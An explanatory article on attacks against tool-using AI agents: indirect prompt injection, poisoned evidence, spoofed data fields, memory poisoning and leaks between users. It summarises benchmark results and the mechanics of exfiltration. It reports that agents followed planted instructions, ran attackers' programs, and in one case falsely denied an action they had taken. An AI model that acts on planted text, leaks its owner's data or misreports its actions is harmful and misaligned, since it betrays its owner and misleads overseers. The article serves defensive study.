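# Prompt injection, poisoned evidence and privacy leakage between users in agents that work in private workspaces

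## What does a workspace agent hold, and who can write to what it reads?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. On request, it can open files, query databases, send messages and change records for its owner, the person it serves. Ordinary software can do these things too, but in an agent the language model chooses each next step based on the text it has received so far.

An agent's workspace is everything it can use for its owner: files, structured records such as budgets and calendars, the tools that read and alter them, and the policies that govern them, such as a rule that spending needs a second person's approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, all for the Model Context Protocol, a standard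 way of offering tools to a model. A growing share of these tools take actions.

Much of what a workspace agent reads comes from people other than its owner. Someone can plant instructions in a document, and the agent may follow them as if its owner had given them (indirect prompt injection). Someone can also supply false data that the agent relies on while still pursuing its owner's task (poisoned evidence). The text may also contain a false claim that a person approved, consented to or ordered something (forged authority). Even with no attacker involved, an agent can pass one person's private facts to another.

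### A constructed purchase

In this invented example, Ana needs 10 units of a part that Carla sells, and Ana's agent negotiates with Carla's agent. Ben approves spending at Ana's company, and his agent brings him requests and records his decisions. Ana will pay at most 9,000, a limit that only she and Ben know. Ana's and Carla's agents settle on 820 a unit, 8,200 in all.

| Agent | May read | May share | May approve |
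|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Ana's request and ceiling; offers from Carla's agent; Ben's recorded decision | With Carla's agent: item, quantity, offers, and whether Ben has approved. With Ben's agent: all of this and the ceiling | Nothing. It may agree terms subject to Ben's approval, and place the order once he has given it |
| Carla's | Carla's stock, price list and lowest acceptable price; offers from Ana's agent | With Ana's agent: stock and quoted prices, never the lowest acceptable price | A sale at or above Carla's lowest price |
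| Ben's | Spending rules, the budget, Ana's ceiling, the proposed terms | With Ana's agent: Ben's decision and his reasons | Nothing of its own. It records an approval after Ben has given it |

Ben approved only the purchase of 10 units from Carla at 820 each. If the price rose to 850, the total of 8,500 would still be under Ana's ceiling, but nobody would have approved the new price. Placing that order would be invalid delegation, which means acting under authority that is missing, expired, out of scope or given by the wrong person.

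The ceiling is harder to handle than a password because Ana's agent needs to share it with Ben's agent but keep it from Carla's. If Carla's agent learned the number, it could hold out for 900 a unit and cost Ana 800 more. A list of secret facts cannot express this difference. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), written about public surveillance, where older theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers, proposes judging each flow of information by the norms of its setting. Gathering and passing on the information must suit that setting and obey its rules of distribution. Nissenbaum (2007) lists roles among the key elements of the theory, along with contexts, norms, appropriateness and principles. Buyer, seller and approver are roles in this sense, and the ceiling may pass from the buyer to the approver but not to the seller.

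### One stream of text

The model reaches Ana's files only through a surrounding program, the host. The host first assembles a text, called the context, that contains the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and Ana's request. The model reads the context and emits a structured call, such as one to open the purchase record. The host executes the call with the passwords and access tokens it holds, and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer instead of a call.

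By the time Ana's agent is ready to order, its context holds the operator's instructions, Ana's request, a budget record, several messages from Carla's agent, a note of Ben's approval, and perhaps a price list that Carla uploaded months ago. These have at least four authors. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and each token it produces depends on all the tokens before it.

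Providers divide the sequence with special markers that assign each stretch a role, such as system (the operator), user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (material from outside). Developers train models to rank these roles, so that a model treats a tool result as information and never as a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the markers govern how a model represents its input. The researchers wrapped identical web text in each of five role markers, so that only the marker varied, and trained a classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% when the whole conversation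 carried the user's marker, so the classification depended on the text's style rather than its markers. On other models, they found the same pattern for text in a user's style inside a tool result. A line in a supplier's file that reads like a request from Ana may therefore register as one.

Role markers and training have some effect. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested obeyed it in at most 2% of runs. They argue that this resistance comes mostly from recognising familiar attacks and will fail against unfamiliar ones. This interpretation fits the probe results.

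The markers also don't identify individual people. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks with several users. None of the interfaces they used gave each user a separate role, so they had to put everyone's messages under the single user role and write the speaker's name into the text, in a phrase, before a colon or in a tag. If an agent serves Ana and Ben together through such an interface, only the name in the text marks whose message it is.

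Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may have the action carried out. Proof of authorship provides only the first. For every tool call, they trace who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the call came from. Deciding whether to allow the call requires both histories. The model cannot verify either one from its context, because the words "Ben approved 8,200" are the same whether or not Ben approved anything.

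Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw in web software that programmers know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant only for data, such as a surname. Programmers now send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it cannot run the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that this fix has no equivalent in language models, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. His argument concerns only the model and leaves open how much protection the surrounding system can provide.

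### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might, for example, send a chatbot a message designed to override the developer's instructions or make the bot reveal them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, and introduced indirect prompt injection. In this form, the attacker never contacts the system and only leaves text where the system is likely to retrieve it. The user is then the victim, and the attack runs with the user's access.

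Greshake and colleagues described several ways for injected text to reach a model. An attacker can place it on a web page or in a code repository, where a search later retrieves it, or email it to an assistant that processes the inbox. A person may unknowingly copy it from a website into a chat. It can also be hidden in an image, or consist of a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's screening model will pass it.

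The harm an agent can do by obeying an instruction depends on what the agent has the power to do. The standard account of this problem, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), long predates language models. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected usage statistics in a file in its own home directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

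Hardy could find no line of code to blame. The routine that wrote debugging output was correct when written and became dangerous only later, when the compiler received the extra permission. He concluded that the fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given write. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that is led to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer who has to hand over a capability can only give the compiler access that he already has.

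Ana's agent fits the description closely. It can read the ceiling and place orders because Ana can, and it spends its time working on text from Carla. If a sentence in Carla's price list led the agent to send her the ceiling, this would appear to the host as an ordinary message from an authorised agent with valid credentials. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but he argues that the model will remain open to confusion, so designers should limit what a confused agent can do.

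### Three settings

The simplest arrangement is one owner with one agent that reads shared material. Anyone with Ana's address can write to her inbox, any member of a shared folder can write to its files, and whoever publishes a web page controls what her agent reads there. If the agent compares suppliers online before it contacts Carla, text from each supplier enters the same context as the ceiling. The agent's answers go to Ana, but its tool calls can send information to other people. An email reaches its addressee, and a comment in a shared document reaches everyone with access to it. Even requesting a web page sends the server the URL, including anything the agent has put into it.

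The purchase itself belongs to a second setting, owned agents, in which each owner has a separate agent and the agents talk to each other. Each agent sees its own workspace and the messages its counterparts send. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in its test deals. An outsider to Ana's company now writes into her agent's context at every turn, with her consent. Ana cannot close this channel, because her agent must read what Carla's agent sends in order to buy anything. Even if Carla is honest, text that a third party planted in her price list can pass into her agent's message and from there into the context of Ana's agent. Whatever Ana's agent writes to Carla's agent also lands in a workspace that Carla controls, and Ana cannot take it back.

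A shared agent serves several users through one system, such as an assistant for a whole department. Every user can write to it and read from it, directly through its answers and sometimes indirectly through a memory that keeps material from earlier conversations. Yang and colleagues note that an agent placed between people may see more than any one of them. If a trading platform ran a single agent for Ana and Carla, the same system would hold Ana's ceiling and Carla's lowest price. With owned agents, separate storage keeps Carla's agent from simply looking up Ana's ceiling. On the platform, that protection would depend on the shared agent's judgement or on access checks around it. The system may also consist of several agents that pass messages to each other. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) counts those messages and the common memory among the places where one user's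 information can reach another.

Real deployments can mix these arrangements. Ana's agent might read a shared folder, then consult the department's assistant, then bargain with Carla's agent, and material from each step could still be in its context or memory during the next.

### Entry point and harm type

An entry point is the channel through which an attack arrives, such as a file, a message, a database row or a tool result. The harm type is what goes wrong as a result. Wang and colleagues distinguish four types, all of which could occur in the purchase. A forged notice of withdrawal harms the joint task if it makes Ana's agent abandon a deal that both sides wanted. A false market report harms the integrity of data and tools if it moves the agreed price from 820 to 880. Privacy is harmed if the ceiling reaches Carla, and authority is harmed if the order goes out on an approval that Ben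 never gave.

One entry point can lead to any of these. A single file in Ana's folder could contain the forged notice, the false report, a planted instruction to disclose the ceiling, or an invented approval. The ceiling could also leak because of an email, a message from Carla's agent or a web page. It could even leak without an attack, if Ana's agent turned down an offer of 920 a unit and truthfully explained that its limit was 900.

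The distinction affects which defence to choose. A filter on incoming email won't catch the same text in a shared folder. A check on everything Ana's agent sends to Carla's would protect the ceiling however the instruction had arrived, but it would let an inflated price through because the agent is supposed to offer prices.

It also matters for measurement, because an attack can reach an agent without doing harm. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the agent reads the attacker's material. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs that end in the harm the attacker sought, and the task success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the legitimate task. A high task success rate doesn't show that an agent is safe. For example, Ana's agent could buy all 10 units at 820 with Ben's valid approval and still have told Carla's agent about the 9,000.

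## How does planted text become an action the owner never asked for?

A line in Carla's price list can make Ana's agent reveal the 9,000 ceiling only if every step of the attack succeeds. Carla must be able to write somewhere the agent may look. The agent must open the file, treat the line as part of its task, and use Ana's access to get the number. The number must then end up where Carla can read it.

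*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't have to be present when the agent acts. Carla might have uploaded the price list months before Ana needed the part, and anyone monitoring the purchase would see only Ana, her agent and an old file.

### Getting the agent to read it

Ana can stop an attack at the first step by keeping outsiders out of her folders, but she can't do the same with her inbox or with messages from Carla's agent. A few files need special care because the agent loads them automatically. *Bad Memory* (2026) examines two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which load certain instruction files at the start of every session. These files often contain project rules, so the model may treat a planted line as another rule.

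An agent has to find any text it isn't given directly. Many assistants search by similarity. They convert the user's question and each stored document into lists of numbers, compare them, and pass the closest few documents to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier experiments skipped this step. Some put the planted text in the user's latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. When Chang and colleagues planted ordinary malicious text in 11 standard document collections, the search never returned it for natural questions, because legitimate documents matched the questions better.

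This protection fails if the attacker can guess the question. The researchers found that a short added passage, tuned to an expected question, brought the planted text into the top results almost every time. In one test, a user asked a group of agents built on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic. In over 80% of trials, a single poisoned email led the agents to send out SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines.

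### Getting the agent to act on it

Once planted text is in the context, the model has to treat it as an instruction for it to work as a command. A false price skips this step, because using prices is already part of the agent's job. Ye and colleagues used a probe that estimates how strongly a model registers a passage as the user's words, and tested whether higher scores predict obedience to planted commands. They hid the same command to upload a private file in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe and 70% of the time when it scored highest. Some framings claimed that the user was speaking, which could have raised obedience for another reason, but the relation held after the researchers controlled for the claimed role.

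Text that imitates the model's own reasoning can have the same effect. Plain commands in web pages rarely worked, but when Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning in the model's style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, they reworded the invented reasoning but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently responded far more to the style than to the argument.

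Planted text also doesn't need to look like an attack. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test case in which the agent should only prepare a local draft, but a planted handoff note makes emailing it seem necessary to finish the job, so the agent sends it. In another case, the user wants the agent to mark a software deployment as fine if it is healthy and roll it back if it is not. The status report correctly shows that the deployment is healthy, but a planted line makes the agent act as if the check had failed and roll it back. Nothing leaks in this second case, but an attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to get anything back.

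OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people. In one example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, an email about staffing changes falsely claimed that the assistant had full authorization to process employee records. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for deep research into the day's emails, a request that helped the attacker by sending the agent through the whole inbox. ChatGPT refuses in most of the attacks known to OpenAI, but that excludes any attacks the company didn't notice.

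If the model doesn't refuse, limits on its access can still stop the attack. An agent that only compares price lists doesn't need Ana's ceiling, and an instruction to reveal it would fail if the agent couldn't look it up. Such limits don't help in the purchase, where the negotiating agent needs both the ceiling and a way to write to Carla's agent.

### From reading to an outgoing request

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, followed an attack through to the attacker's server. In their scenario, a person asks a chatbot to summarise a web page. The attacker wrote the page but controls no other part of the system and knows nothing about the model's internals. Page styling hides some of the text from the person, but the chatbot processes it. The chatbot's memory, which the service supplies with each question, holds the person's private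 information.

The hidden text first redirects the chatbot from the summary to a second page. That page contains material meant to overcome the model's refusal to leak personal data. The chatbot then inserts the person's birthday into a third web address and requests it. Websites commonly log the addresses they receive, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes, so the attacker only has to read the log to get the birthday.

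The researchers ran this chain on ChatGPT 5.2 in February 2026 with an invented birthday. Their server logged three requests within five seconds, the last of which contained the birthday. In a separate experiment on ChatGPT 5.3, they measured only the redirection step. An older technique, which pretends the assistant has already finished its task, worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). Their own technique makes the user's request look like part of a worked example, so the attacker's text seems to be the real task. It worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%).

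The researchers showed that the full attack chain could work on a deployed chatbot, but the 72% is not a leakage rate. The complete attack also has to overcome the model's refusal, and they judged it only qualitatively. They also kept the user's request fixed, although a real attacker would have to predict it. All the experiments were in Korean, and small changes in tone affected the results.

Defenders can interrupt such a chain at several points. Yang, Na and Choi suggest showing users the hidden text before the agent receives it, and blocking requests that would put private data into an attacker's web address. OpenAI says an attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. ChatGPT has a check at the sink that either blocks a request that would send information from the conversation to a third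 party or asks the user to confirm it. A stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed at its release, limits outgoing requests generally. Planted text can still reach the model in that mode and distort its answers.

Attackers can also lengthen the chain. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) orders known incidents by date and finds that attacks grew from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five. Some of the added stages let an injection survive into later sessions or move to other systems.

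### APEX-Harm

The victim in the chatbot study handed the attacker's page directly to the model. An agent at work usually chooses which files to open, and *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around that choice. It uses 15 tasks from APEX-Agents, an existing set written by investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, with five tasks from each field. Each task comes with 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar. The researchers chose tasks that had taken an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 30 and 100 turns.

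The attacker is someone, such as a colleague, who has legitimate permission to write to shared folders. He knows at most three or four keywords from the user's request and cannot use the user's email account, so he needs the agent to act for him. The researchers gave him 24 possible goals. Sixteen involve outside contact, such as emailing a file to an outside address or visiting a web address. The other eight put information where an unauthorised colleague can see it, for example by saving a client's credit score in a shared folder.

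Each of the six attack categories has 30 attacks, or 180 in all. The researchers ran each attack once on each of twelve models, for 2,160 runs. They judged whether an attack succeeded from the final state of the workspace and the recorded web requests. They counted a run as exposed if a tool result contained the planted instruction, including the action and its target; a filename alone did not count. Exposure applies only to the first four categories, because in the other two the user's own request directs the agent to the attacker's program.

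| What the attacker does | Average exposure | Average success | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants instructions in advance in files, emails, chats or calendar events | 89% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 50% |
| Plants a program in advance, with a note asking the agent to run it | 88% | 29% | 3% | 0% | 67% |
| Plants instructions while the agent is working | 62% | 17% | 3% | 0% | 27% |
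| Plants a program while the agent is working: without / with the user's permission to follow instructions in files | 49% / 58% | 20% / 25% | 13% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 27% / 33% |
| Replaces a task-specific program that the user asked the agent to run: needing no further input / needing input from the agent | not measured | 84% / 81% | 13% / 27% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 93% |
| Supplies a general-purpose program that the user asks the agent to run | not measured | 73% | 3% | 80% | 80% |
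| All categories | 73% (first four) | 41% | 8% | 28% | 58% |

Overall, attackers succeeded least often against Anthropic's Opus 5 and most often against Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The ranking compares settings as well as models, because Opus 5 ran at maximum reasoning effort and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort.

Small differences in the table may be chance, because each model met each attack only once. For a variant with 15 runs, one run changes the rate by almost 7 points. Even zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The researchers also fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a real insider could study a refusal and try again. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

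Fixed rules settled 94% of the success checks and 70% of the exposure checks. Gemini 3.6 Flash, itself one of the tested models, judged the rest. One person reviewed 60 of those judgements and agreed with 38 of 40 on exposure and all 20 on success. The sample is small, and it includes only two success cases in which Gemini had found no harm.

### Exposure and compliance

Instructions planted in advance reached the agent in 89% of runs and succeeded in 23%, so about one exposed run in four ended in harm. Models responded very differently after reading the text. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, read it in 83% of runs and never followed it. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, read it in 97% and carried out the attack in 67%.

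An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it rarely reads the planted text. When the attacker planted instructions during the run, attacks succeeded in 13% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 37% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Luna also read the instructions in only 13% of runs, which suggests that it obeyed nearly every time it read them. DeepSeek read them in 97% of runs, so it resisted more often than not. Luna had the lowest task score of the 12 models in this category, so it may have missed the planted text partly because it did less of the work.

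A high task score did not mean that a model was safe either. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score, 0.877 out of 1, but attacks on it succeeded in 33% of runs.

These exposure rates are far above the zero that Chang and colleagues found for ordinary planted text, probably because the systems search differently. A similarity search has to pick a few documents from a large collection, whereas an agent in a folder of a few hundred files can look through the names and open any file that seems useful.

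### New files and existing files

Yang, Bibi and colleagues tested whether an attacker does best by inserting text into a document that the agent is sure to need. Their attacker knew the user's complete request and had watched one earlier run to see which files the agent opened. They compared these insertions with new, short files named after the task, using 20 runs per method and model.

The attack succeeded much more often when the instruction was planted in a new file than when it was inserted into an existing one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent read the instruction in 85% of runs with new files, and the attack succeeded in 50%. Insertions at the top of an existing file reached the agent in 20% of runs, and insertions near a relevant passage in 45%, but neither ever succeeded. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attack succeeded in 75% of runs with new files and 10% with each kind of insertion.

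How agents read files may explain the gap. In the attack runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 88% of direct tool calls executed code, and the agent used such code to search files and inspect spreadsheets. A short program can extract the figures the agent needs from a long document without printing the planted line, while a small new file is easier to read whole.

The files' task-related names seem to have mattered less than the fact that the files were new. When the attacker lacked the keywords and had to use generic names, success fell from 50% to 45% for Terra and from 75% to 60% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, still far above the rates for insertions. For DeepSeek V4 Flash it rose slightly, from 25% to 30%. So in Ana's workspace, a new file from an unexpected author may deserve more suspicion than a changed line in Carla's old price list, at least with agents that read in this way.

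### Colleagues and outsiders

Agents guarded more against sending information outside than against showing it to colleagues who had no right to see it. Yang, Bibi and colleagues split the results for three models by destination, and the table gives the number of successful attacks.

| Model | Planted in advance: external | Planted in advance: internal | Planted during the run: external | Planted during the run: internal |
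|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 14 | 15 of 16 | 0 of 14 | 14 of 16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 of 14 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 14 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 of 14 | 12 of 16 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 16 |

Differences in how often the models read the planted text don't explain the gap. DeepSeek read it in all of these runs, and Terra read the text planted during the run less often in the internal cases. In its recorded reasoning, DeepSeek treated saving a client code in a shared folder as a harmless file operation, with no exfiltration. When the planted instruction was to email the user's request to an outside address, it refused and named exfiltration as the risk. It seems to have recognised the email as a familiar form of theft, but not to have considered who could open the shared folder.

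In Nissenbaum's account of privacy, a colleague can be the wrong recipient just as a stranger can. If Ana's agent saved her ceiling in a folder for the whole deal, and Carla could open that folder, the effect would be the same as emailing the ceiling to Carla.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. These counts imply a 53% success rate against DeepSeek for instructions planted in advance, but the main results report 27%. The goals also differed in what was requested, such as forwarding a one-time password or recording a client's country, and an agent might treat one request as more suspicious than another wherever the information went.

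### Programs the user asked for

GPT-6 Astra read the planted instructions in 80% of runs but never carried out an attack in the first four categories. In the other two, where the user had asked it to run a program the attacker controlled, attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs. Attacks on Sonnet 5 also never succeeded in the first four categories, but they succeeded in 50% to 80% of runs in the other two. Every attack in those two categories succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra.

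These attacks avoid the step at which the models had resisted. The owner asks the agent to run a program for a calculation, but the program also does something else, such as forwarding a one-time password to the attacker. Resistance to planted instructions gives little protection here, because the agent is following its owner's request and doesn't have to mistake a stranger's text for one.

To break this chain, the agent has to inspect the program and use what it finds to decide whether to run it. Attacks succeeded least often when the program was in readable source code, but many still worked. In one run, Astra tried to read a compiled program as text, got an error, and ran it in the next step. In another, Opus 5 issued the commands to run and inspect a program together, so it recognised the danger only after the harm was done. Some programs stopped and requested private information as a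 missing input, and agents fetched it as if fixing a technical fault.

Opus 5 still did best in these categories, with attack success rates between 3% and 27%. The difference in reasoning effort makes it hard to say how much of its lead over Astra comes from the model itself.

An agent's account of such a run may also be wrong. In one case, Sonnet 5 ran the attacker's program, read its source code 15 messages later, and warned the user about it. In its final answer, it denied running the mail-forwarding part, but the mailbox contained the forwarded email.

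## How can false evidence mislead an agent that follows no planted instruction?

Suppose Ana's agent looks up the market price of the part before it bargains with Carla's agent. The going rate is 820 a unit, but someone has planted a false price reference of 890 in a shared folder. When Carla's agent asks for 890, Ana's agent compares the offer with the reference, judges it fair and accepts. Ten units cost 8,900, which is under Ana's 9,000 ceiling, so the budget check passes. Ben sees the offer beside the same reference and approves it, and Ana overpays by 700.

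Ana's agent stayed on its task and reasoned correctly from a false premise. The file contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions won't flag it. Other safeguards also miss the problem because the order goes to the right seller, Ben's approval is genuine, and the ceiling stays secret. The run would count as a task success, so a test reveals the harm only if it scores the attack separately, as Wang and colleagues' WeClawArena does.

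The ceiling limits the loss. At 910 a unit, the total would be 9,100 and the agent would have to stop. But the fair total is 800 below the ceiling, and an attacker can take most of that 800 by keeping the false total under the ceiling.

False evidence doesn't always come from an attacker. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) is a benchmark in which a tool call succeeds and returns a plausible, correctly formatted result that is wrong. The errors include outdated summaries, unit-conversion bugs and mislabelled data, as well as tampering. The underlying data stay correct, so an agent can often catch the error by recomputing the figure. Ana's agent can't do that if the planted reference is its only source.

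### Data that imitates trusted data

An attacker can also falsify information about a text, such as who wrote it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an agent reads into trusted data, which the tool or the agent itself generates, and untrusted data, which outsiders control. An email's sender field and the ID number of a button on a web page are trusted data, while the body of the email is untrusted.

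Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the text that the attacker adds to U. The two kinds of attack then differ in how the model treats A:

- Instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
- Agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In agent data injection, the model responds to an attacker's text almost as if it were part of the trusted data. The attacker imitates the punctuation that separates data fields. A conventional program reads this punctuation by exact rules, but a model infers the structure and can accept an imitation. Similar punctuation inside an email's body can then look to the model like the start of a second email from someone else. Choi and colleagues tested five imitations, some using dollar signs or curly quotation marks, on structured records with GPT-5.2, and the attack succeeded 36% to 43% of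 the time. Across the six models they tested, complete fake records worked much better (31% to 43%) than loose fragments (12% to 20%).

They also demonstrated the technique on real products:

| Imitated field | Where the attacker writes | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID number of a button | A product review | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The agent clicks "Buy Now" while summarising reviews |
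| Author and role | A comment on a software fault | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent runs a stranger's command as the maintainer's fix |
| Record of an earlier tool call | The description of a proposed code change | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent merges malicious code it never read |
| Sender | The body of an email | ChatGPT, Claude | The agent names the wrong sender |
| Author | A message in the chat service Slack | Claude Code | The agent attributes the message to an administrator |

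The button attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because the browser gives page elements random ID numbers that the attacker couldn't predict. Asking the user for approval helped little. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say which element it would click. The coding agents explained their actions, but their explanations repeated the false information, so the developer would see a routine step, according to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026). An attacker could presumably put Ben's name on a forged approval in the same way.

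Choi and colleagues first gave the six models 157 test cases with simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The attacks succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases with structured records and 33% to 100% with web pages. They then ran agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, chat and travel tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no added defences, 49.1% of 108 data injection attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections.

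| Added defence | Data injection success |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Detector that scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning the actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model that reads untrusted data and cannot call tools | 25.0% |
| Rules limiting tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
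| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The detector detected none of the 108 attacks. The second model flagged 14, but identified the false data as the cause in only one. These results are expected, because the agent's actions fit the user's request. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% without defences to 36.5%. All the agent results come from one model, released in December 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

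Like the random ID numbers in Atlas, random suffixes prevent the attacker from predicting the name of the field he wants to imitate. The attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a list of transactions to be totaled. Agents counted these items even though they had the wrong suffix. If Ana's agent averaged quotes of 810, 820 and 830, it would get 820. A fake fourth quote of 1,100 would raise the average to 890.

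In the tests on models alone, removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text cut the attack success rate on structured records to 3% or less. But accuracy on honest records fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because ordinary content such as web addresses and file paths uses the same characters.

### False content that persists in memory

Many agents save notes in long-term memory and consult them in later sessions. If Ana's agent notes that the part sells for 890, deleting the planted reference no longer helps, because the note remains. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests this persistence by splitting each case into two sessions. The agent reads the attacker's text in the first session. In the second, the text is gone and the agent gets a legitimate task, so the text can influence it only through memory.

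*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies GhostWriter, an attack on an office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. The attacker can send messages to the assistant's owner but can't access the assistant or its memory. In one example, the attacker sends an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the owner later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

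The researchers tested five memory systems with four models in 16 scenarios, each repeated five times. They first loaded each memory with a simulated week of work. The false content entered memory in about 98% of attempts. The researchers report that it changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that ended in harm may be lower.

The researchers wrote each attack in two styles. One gave direct orders, and the other stated false facts or made polite requests. A model trained to filter out prompt injections caught neither style. A GPT model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the direct orders but only 6% of the messages in the second style. Some of those messages made requests, so the 6% doesn't measure how well the GPT model recognises false facts alone.

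A memory system's vulnerability also depended on how it used its records. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks, had the lowest GhostWriter rates, between 28% and 63%. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples rather than authoritative facts. But a system's resistance to commands was a poor predictor of its resistance to false memories. ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did.

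As a defence, the researchers had a model score each candidate memory before saving it, using criteria such as possible harm and trust in the source. Under the strictest version, an average of 15% of the attacks entered memory with three of the models, but 77% did with Llama 3.1 8B. A further check at retrieval reduced the overall success rate of attacks to below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. The scoring also assigns a trust score of 0.8 out of 1 to a colleague's message and 0 to an unknown outsider's, which would help a dishonest colleague.

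### A false routine

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a live installation of OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. They connected it to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe, in test mode so that no money moved. They ran 88 cases five times on each of four models. Of these cases, 12 were harmful scenarios without poisoning and 76 were poisoned variants. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

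In one scenario, the attacker gets the agent to record, falsely, that its owner regularly issues a batch of refunds. When someone later requests the usual refunds, the request seems routine and the agent pays them. Without the false record, it asks for confirmation first. The agent still processes refunds as requested, but the record changes whether it judges the request to be unusual.

| Model | Attack success without poisoning | With poisoned knowledge |
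|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% |

Poisoning other parts of the agent also raised the average, to 64.3% when the researchers changed files describing the owner and the agent's rules, and to 68.3% when they installed malicious add-ons.

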